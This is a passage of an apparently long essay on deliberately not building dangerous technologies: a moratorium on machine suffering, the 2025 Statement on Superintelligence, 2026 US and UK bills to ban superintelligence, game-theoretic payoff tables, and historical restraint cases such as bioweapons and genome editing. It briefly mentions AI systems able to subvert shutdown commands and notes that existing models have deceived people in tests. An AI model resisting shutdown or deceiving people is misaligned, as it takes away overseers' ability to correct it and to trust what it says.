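He argues that a conscious machine might be able to suffer, and that people could copy it many times and run it at high speed. One mistake in its design could cause suffering on an enormous scale. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) warns that the suffering could be accidental, and that we might not notice it because tests may be too crude to detect it and it may not look as we expect. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) connects this ignorance to the precautionary principle, since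 nobody can reliably assess or relieve an experience they don't understand.

Metzinger also describes what would remove the danger. In the account given by *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), he thinks a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions at once:

- It is conscious.
- It has a model of itself.
- Some of its states feel bad to it.
- It cannot recognise its model of itself as a model, so it experiences the bad states as simply its own.

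If engineers could reliably avoid any one of these, the machine would not suffer, but researchers disagree about whether engineers can do so. *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020) explores how a conscious machine might work well without suffering, while *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) concerns networks that avoid felt experience altogether. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) is more doubtful, because pain helps animals regulate their behaviour and it might not be possible to build a machine that does the same without suffering.

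Engineers could try to block all four conditions. If each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, all four would fail only about 6 per cent of the time. But if the engineers misunderstood consciousness, the attempts could easily fail together, and every copy of the machine would have the same fault.

A proof that machines cannot be conscious would defeat Metzinger's argument, but nobody has one. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues instead that his case rests on a kind of category error common in discussions of AI. Metzinger expects researchers to refine the moratorium as they learn more, and they might end it before 2050 or extend it.

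A created being could complain that nobody asked whether it wanted to exist, and better engineering would not answer that complaint. The title page of Shelley's *Frankenstein* quotes Adam making it to God in Milton's *Paradise Lost*: "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay / To mould me man?" But nobody asks children either, and most people don't think parents wrong their children by having them, so the lack of consent can't by itself make creation wrong.

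Seana Shiffrin, an American philosopher, argued in 1999 that it matters that a being cannot consent to its own creation. She imagined a rich man who drops gold from a plane onto people he cannot consult. They become wealthy, but the gold breaks one person's arm. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm to save his life, but Shiffrin thought that nobody may injure a stranger just to make him better off. Creating someone is more like dropping the gold, because a being that doesn't exist has nothing to be rescued from.

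The usual answer to both complaints is that the being has a life worth living. The British philosopher Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why this is difficult to dispute. In one of his examples, a 14-year-old girl has a child instead of waiting, and the child gets a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, so if this child's life is worth living, her decision has not made him worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. He still thought she had a reason to wait, because when the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been.

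The same goes for artificial beings. Suppose a company can train either a contented agent or a miserable one whose life is only just worth living. If it trains the miserable one, that agent can't complain that the other choice would have been better for it, but the company should still have trained the contented one. If a being's life is worth living, its creator can deny having made it worse off by creating it, but that doesn't excuse a careless design. The creator can't use this defence when the being's life is not worth living. If a company runs 1,000 agents and ten of them suffer terribly, the happiness of the other 990 doesn't help those ten.

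### When the right design is none

Most designers will never have to decide about superintelligence or a conscious machine. Eric Baumer and Six Silberman, researchers in human–computer interaction, wrote *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011) for more ordinary projects. They suggested asking three questions:

- Could something simpler, or something that isn't technology, work equally well?
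- Would the technology do more harm than the problem it is meant to solve?
- Does it solve the real problem, or only a version that a computer can handle?

A published list of fair rents might work as well as the landlord's agent. The agent might also create so much ill feeling that good tenants leave. If the landlord's real problem is that local people can't afford the rent, better negotiation won't solve it.

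According to Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023), Chelsea Barabas, a doctoral student at MIT, and her team wanted to improve the algorithms that advise judges on whether to release defendants before trial. Community organisers persuaded her that the work could perpetuate a larger injustice. Refusing the project led the team to a better idea, and they built a tool that estimated the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty.

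In 2020 the American Institute of Architects banned its members from designing execution chambers or spaces for prolonged solitary confinement. The main argument against refusing, given in the same article, is that less humane architects may do the work instead, and the prisoners may be worse off. Supporters of the ban reply that even a well-designed execution chamber helps keep an unjust system going. Whether they are right depends partly on whether the refusal makes such places harder to build.

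In Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer*, Cristopher Moore and C. Brandon Ogbunu think people harmed by AI should demand "ownership and control, not abstinence". They compare refusing all AI to abstinence-only sex education, which has not worked well. They think communities that avoid AI will lose its benefits and understand its dangers less, since billions of people already have access to it. Moore and Ogbunu want public experts who can test systems and help people decide whether and when to use them.

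This argument is convincing for chatbots, which exist whether or not a particular school uses them, but less so for technologies nobody has built, since people can still prevent those from becoming widespread. It also assumes that somebody can control the technology. Public ownership of a superintelligence would not help if neither its owners nor its makers could control it.

### Saying what is forbidden

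Anyone who wants a ban has to say what it covers. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence. It would punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Descriptions of the bill define superintelligence differently. The table includes one from a summary of the bill quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, and another from the sponsors' announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It compares them with the definition published alongside the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and with the rule that Scher and colleagues propose for an international agreement.

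| Proposal | What it would forbid |
|---|---|
| 2025 Statement | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
| The bill, in Orlando Advocate | AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| The bill, in MeriTalk | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains, or could easily be modified to do so |
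| Scher and colleagues | Training any new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations |

An AI as good as an ordinary person at most mental work would fit the description in MeriTalk but fall far short of the Statement's definition. Some people would argue that today's best models already match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and a court would have to decide which humans to compare them with.

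The last rule is much easier to apply, because developers can count operations before they start training. But it covers far more than superintelligence. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods let developers do more with the same computing power. They also want to restrict some research, and admit that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI.

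Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replies that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a campaign, but everybody already knew what a child was, and legislators eventually had to choose an age.

### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in" (full text in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The early signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

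Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the 2025 call for a prohibition, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but simply a demand for adequate safety measures. By the usual definition, however, it is a moratorium. The Institute's 2023 letter had called for an immediate pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Unlike that pause, which could have ended with the problem unsolved, the 2025 prohibition would have no end date.

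Signatories could also support it for incompatible reasons. Hardin quotes Bengio on what scientists must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests that Bengio would let developers continue once that work was done. The actor Stephen Fry calls superintelligence "a frontier too far" and sees no need for it. He might therefore still object if developers met both conditions, even if Bengio was satisfied.

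They could disagree much sooner about what to stop. The blogger Zvi, who signed the Statement, reads it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* as forbidding only work with a substantial chance of directly producing a superintelligence. On that reading, most AI companies could carry on as before while superintelligence remained years away. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement to put such a prohibition into practice, but theirs would stop development much earlier, before anyone built AI that could automate AI research.

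Dean Ball, a critic of the Statement who writes about AI policy, said he would have kept quiet if it had said "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to "until proven safe" because he couldn't see how existing research would continue. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and had assumed the Statement included the conditions as a concession to people like Ball. But Ball had noticed a real difficulty. Under "until proven safe", somebody has to decide what counts as evidence of safety and which experiments researchers may run to get it, while a simple "never" can express a moral view without anybody administering it.

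A commenter on Zvi's article asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Probably few had by the time people began using them. But some AI developers, unlike the makers of mobile phones, have warned that their product might cause human extinction, so it is reasonable to ask for more agreement on AI.

The Statement refuses the technology for now and demands deliberation before anyone reverses that decision. It doesn't specify who should deliberate, how many scientists make a consensus or how much support counts as buy-in. Depending on how those details are settled, the refusal could become something close to a permanent ban. For example, if buy-in meant support from two-thirds of the public, and the 30 per cent of Americans who answered "never" in the Institute's poll didn't change their minds, about 95 per cent of everyone else would have to agree.

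## Making a decision not to build hold

Winning a majority for a ban on superintelligence would achieve little if someone outside the ban built it anyway. According to the inevitability argument, someone will build any technology that is possible and useful, so restraint only changes who builds it. People make this argument about many technologies besides AI. If it were correct, the holding step in the chain of foresight, decision and holding would fail for every project, and displacement would cancel whatever a review achieved.

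### A strong claim and a weaker one

The strong claim is that nobody can prevent a possible and useful technology from existing, even if every government tries. People seldom put a date on this, which makes it hard to test. If fifty years pass and the technology hasn't appeared, a believer can say it will come later or that it can't have been very useful. To make the claim testable, the believer has to give a date and a test of usefulness that doesn't depend on whether anyone built the technology. Even if the claim is true in the long run, a ban that held for thirty years would give researchers thirty more years to work on safety.

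The weaker claim is that a builder that stops alone loses customers or military power to rivals that carry on, so few builders will stop, and those that do will have little effect. Anthropic's policy of no longer pausing when a competitor is close behind reflects this worry. But this claim does not rule out all the rivals stopping together.

### When stopping alone is pointless

In this example with invented numbers, two equally capable companies are each deciding whether to build a dangerous agent. A company that builds alone earns 60, and if both build, each earns 30. If either builds, each company also faces an expected loss from a possible catastrophe, which is the same whether one or both build. The table shows one company's result when that loss is 40 and when it is 70.

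| This company | Its rival | Result if the expected loss is 40 | Result if the expected loss is 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds | Builds | −10 | −40 |
| Stops | Builds | −40 | −70 |
| Builds | Stops | 20 | −10 |
| Stops | Stops | 0 | 0 |

If the rival builds, stopping is pointless in both columns, because the company gives up 30 and faces the same danger. Yet both companies would do better if they both stopped.

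Whether the companies can keep an agreement to stop depends on the size of the loss. When the loss is 40, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which each can gain 20 by breaking the agreement, so they need inspectors and penalties. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability q and the penalty is F, a company can expect to lose by cheating when qF is greater than 20. With a penalty of 50, the inspectors would have to catch more than 40 per cent of cheats.

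When the loss is 70, the agreement needs no penalties, because even a company that builds alone ends up 10 worse off. Each company only has to be confident that the other will stop. Penalties become unnecessary once the loss exceeds 60, the value of winning. Two governments are therefore much better placed to agree if both expect superintelligence to kill everyone than if they expect the winner to prosper. President Trump appears to expect the winner to prosper. He said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call.

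The table assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If racing made both companies careless, the expected loss might rise from 40 with one builder to 75 with two. A company whose rival was building would then get −45 by building too and −40 by stopping, so it should stop even without an agreement.

### Counting technologies that never appeared

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, collected cases of restraint in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. In the early 1990s, the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year AI programme to develop "machines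 that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

Maas argues that people underestimate how often states choose not to build dangerous weapons, because they remember the weapons that were built, while those that weren't appear only in footnotes or leave no record. When people do hear of an abandoned weapon, they tend to assume it would never have worked.

States sometimes abandon a technology because it would not work, and those cases are not evidence of restraint. Suppose states consider 100 dangerous technologies, build 60 and abandon 40. If historians remember all 60 but only 10 of the 40, they will think states abandon about 14 per cent of such technologies, when the true figure is 40 per cent. But if 30 of the 40 were unworkable, states gave up only 10 of the 70 they could have built, which is also about 14 per cent. Overlooking abandoned technologies and counting unworkable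 ones as restraint are errors that cancel out in this example, but nobody knows whether they do in the real record.

The reasons behind the cases on Maas's list also vary widely. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Weavers waited about five thousand years for the flying shuttle, apparently because nobody had thought of it. Maas finds genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only a few cases. Those few cast doubt on the strong claim, but they are not a reliable basis for estimating how often restraint works when a technology is both workable and wanted.

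### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the United States' offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, before the country had an agreement with any other country to give up such weapons. They were unreliable in battle, the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and developing biological weapons further might have shown poorer states a cheap way to threaten it.

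The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. Nearly 190 states have joined, but the treaty has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and broke it almost immediately. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked with the army on weapons based on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and two years later the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow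 strip downwind of the site.

Western governments had suspected for years that the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons, but they learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a senior official at Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too, until he toured their old sites in 1991. He may have written this to justify his work. But if his colleagues believed the same, Nixon's decision to end the American programme had not reassured the people running the Soviet one, whom it most needed to reassure.

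Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the treaty. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheating and expose military and commercial secrets. The first objection is hard to dismiss, since a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax.

The United States stopped alone, which put it in the second row of the payoff table, but it lost little because the weapons were worth little to it. The treaty failed to restrain the largest biological weapons programme in history, but it was still worth having. Most states never started a programme, and no state is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale in war since the treaty took effect. A ban on superintelligence that one major state violated would be worth much less, if those who want a ban are right that a single superintelligence could end in extinction.

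### Heritable genome editing

In December 2015, scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington on human genome editing. CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA, had made it realistic to edit an embryo so that the resulting person would pass the change on to their children. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to do this in patients until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed on the proposed use. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets much the same two conditions.

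He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead without meeting either condition. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics already had a safe way to prevent a father from passing it on. Chinese investigators found that He had forged an ethical review document. In December 2019, after a third child had been born from an edited embryo, a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

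A second summit opened in Hong Kong days after the announcement. Its organisers condemned what He had done but said it was time to define a responsible route towards clinical trials. Some scientists thought this conceded too much. In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and 16 others asked in *Nature* for a moratorium. One of them, Paul Berg, had led the call for the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA. The group wanted each country to halt clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and then to allow a use only after public notice, a transparent assessment and broad agreement within that country.

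Baylis and colleagues reported in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo, and none expressly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has prevented the Food and Drug Administration from considering clinical trials of this procedure since 2015.

If the strong inevitability claim were true in the short term, others would probably have followed He quickly. The method was cheap, many laboratories could use it, and some parents wanted it. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he planned to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but the health ministry called clinical use premature and he didn't go ahead. In the seven years after He's announcement, nobody publicly confirmed another birth from an edited embryo.

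Commercial interest has since grown. In May 2025 three organisations representing researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. Within months, American start-ups were openly working towards gene-edited babies. Manhattan Genomics said it wanted to prevent inherited disease. Preventive announced about $30 million in funding, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company's backers included OpenAI's Sam Altman and that it had looked at countries where the work might be legal. Preventive says it will first find out whether the technique can be made safe. That is consistent with the 2015 safety conditions, but a company with investors will find it harder than a university laboratory to conclude that the technique cannot be made safe.

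### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, but living things use almost exclusively one of the two. Their proteins contain left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can make yet, would reverse both.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, argued in *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without triggering much of a defence. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. Mirror-image food is scarce, but some ordinary bacteria can live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, and a mirror version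 could too. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself and gave it up.

The group thought that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would be very expensive to create. They asked researchers not to try to create one and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe. They didn't object to making individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

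Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where to set the limit. Much of the difficulty concerns the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. It would help chemists produce those drugs but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror organisms.

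The warning about mirror bacteria came about as early as a warning can be useful, before any company had customers or factories that depended on them. The restraint is still untested, because researchers have so far agreed not to do something they can't yet do. A better test will come when a laboratory has a mirror ribosome and only a few steps are left. Publishing the warning also carried a risk, because anyone looking for a terrible weapon could learn from it what to aim for.

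### Why some bans are easier to keep

The three cases differ in ways that affect how long restraint is likely to last.

| | Cost of building | How easily others can detect it | Possible builders | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Modest for a crude weapon, very high for a programme like the Soviet one | Poorly, because the equipment has peaceful uses | Many states and a few groups | No legal market, and doubtful military value |
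| Heritable genome editing | Low | Poorly before a birth | Many laboratories working with fertility clinics | Possibly large |
| Mirror bacteria | High | Fairly well while the work needs specialists and unusual materials | Few, and none yet able | Small, since mirror molecules offer most of the benefits |
| Frontier AI | Very high | Well for the largest data centres, poorly for new methods | A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China | Enormous |

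Profit is the biggest obstacle to restraining AI. A company can sell each model it builds on the way to superintelligence, whereas a partly built mirror bacterium is worth very little. According to Maas, this is one reason AI differs from the technologies that states abandoned on their own, which often took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way. He adds that a single institution often controlled those technologies, and that the public sometimes disliked them. Public attitudes toward AI may be changing, judging by polls from 2025 and 2026, but no single institution controls it.

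A ban is more likely to hold when there are few builders. If it holds only when every builder complies, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of complying, the ban has about an 86 per cent chance of holding with three builders and about a 36 per cent chance with twenty. A ban is therefore easiest to keep while the technology is expensive, because few can afford to build it.

High cost also makes AI easier to detect, although less so than the size of the newest data centres suggests. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations therefore needs about 2,900 of these chips for 100 days, and they would fit into an ordinary-looking industrial building. Inspectors would have to know where the chips were, which is why the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, led by the United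 States and China, relies on tracking them. Scher and colleagues say verification matters so much because the parties don't trust each other.

Better methods would weaken any fixed limit on computing. If they reduced the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²⁴ in a little over two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better methods, which is much harder to observe than a data centre.

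### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill on 23 September.

The bill's definition became narrower during the month. The early summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that merely matched people. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a person at most mental work. Under the summary's definition, the bill might have banned GPT-6 Astra, which had just gone on sale.

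Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* that the bill text no longer covers AI merely for matching human abilities. The 3 September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), had also included systems that can subvert shutdown commands in the ban. Under the later announcement, a regulator would instead require that ability to be removed from such systems.

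The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. A separate, temporary pause would apply to advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That threshold is ten times the limit Scher and colleagues want, and DeepSeek-R1 falls between the two. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would affect any new model trained on that scale.

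The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This gives the president a lot of control over its length. The president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. The department would also monitor models for dangerous abilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which assumes that people could still destroy one.

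Casar also told reporters that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions, but Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the department to monitor. If the bill does ban every system able to deceive people, it might cover most of the industry, because existing models have done so in tests.

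People who broke the law could go to prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They present the bill as a way to hold companies to their word, since OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all promised at some point to stop or pause if they couldn't make a model safe.

The bill to ban superintelligence had little chance in the Republican Congress in September. Common Dreams reports in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* that Trump told the United Nations the day before the bill was introduced that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". In November, Sanders urged the "new Democratic majority" to pass a ban. But Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

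### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026 to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without the government's help.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) lists 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service among the signatories, who came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading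 was due on 13 November.

A British ban on superintelligence would stop few of the leading developers, although Google DeepMind is based in London. The request to use the G20 may matter more than the bill, because a country that has banned superintelligence at home can at least ask others to do the same without seeming to want it for itself.

### A narrow ban, or a lead for China

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a ban could leave most people's lives unchanged. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say people could keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars. They say governments could also make exceptions for medical AI, as long as it was supervised and didn't become dangerously general, and could permit more with better ways of checking how people use AI chips. They also suggest building off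 switches into chips, though they don't think these would solve the problem alone.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that governments can enforce a decision not to build a technology because they already restrict so much else. American states license hairdressers, and no private company may enrich uranium without government oversight. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that governments regulate technology far too much in many cases, such as housing and new medicines, so it would be unfair to accuse them of disliking technology in general.

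Uranium control is a better comparison than hairdresser licensing, because a country can gain power over others by building nuclear weapons. States have kept uranium under fairly close control for decades, and most of those that considered nuclear weapons don't have them. But nine states do, and several built theirs against the wishes of the existing nuclear powers.

The main objection to the American bill is that it would stop American companies before seeking agreement with other countries. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international deal. The United States would be in the position of the company in the payoff table that stops while its rival builds. The bill includes export controls, which could slow other countries down, and a pause shorter than the American lead would leave the United States ahead. But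 nobody knows in advance how long the pause would last, and Chinese developers could use published American research in the meantime.

Sanders compares the task to nuclear arms control. In an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, he said that Ronald Reagan had negotiated with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and "I think we can do that again now." Reagan and Gorbachev's 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites. But both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither had to rely on the treaty for its survival. A ban on superintelligence would require more trust but, in one respect, a smaller sacrifice, since neither country would have to destroy a weapon it already depended on.

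An agreement with China is more likely if its leaders see superintelligence as a danger to themselves. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, says China is also concerned about existential risk and that it is too early to give up on diplomacy. Whether he is right about China's leaders matters more than almost anything in the bill, because it determines which column of the payoff table applies.

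### Staff who want their employers to stop

Some people building frontier models have asked for limits on their own work. In July 2026 staff at AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the pace of development. Several current employees then endorsed the American bill, which goes well beyond slowing development. The Los Angeles Times quotes two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and that nobody should take the gamble. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking for himself, expects the present course to end in an existential catastrophe.

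If they believe that a rival would replace their company, they can consistently keep working there while asking for a law that stops everyone. Similarly, a company in the first column of the table would rather both companies stopped but won't stop alone. Anyone who wants to keep a well-paid job can use the same reasoning as an excuse, so it is more credible from people who publicly support a law that would end part of their work.

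In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, challenged the industry's habit of treating superintelligence as inevitable and asking only how to make it safe. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, he wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". He believes people can build AI that gives everyone more control over their lives, but that the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path" to do so.

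Wang did not reject the whole inevitability argument, since he also wrote in his post that "superintelligence is arriving". He may mean that people will build very capable AI but can still choose not to put it in charge. That choice would be hard to maintain for the reasons in the payoff table. A company or army that let its AI decide everything could act faster than one that waited for people to decide.

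Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed with Wang's essay but noted that it did not say Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. He proposed that companies immediately stop training new frontier models and that the United States negotiate a deal with China. Wang runs one of the few laboratories that might build a superintelligence, so he could start by saying which models Meta would refuse to train and whether it would support a law holding its rivals to the same limit.
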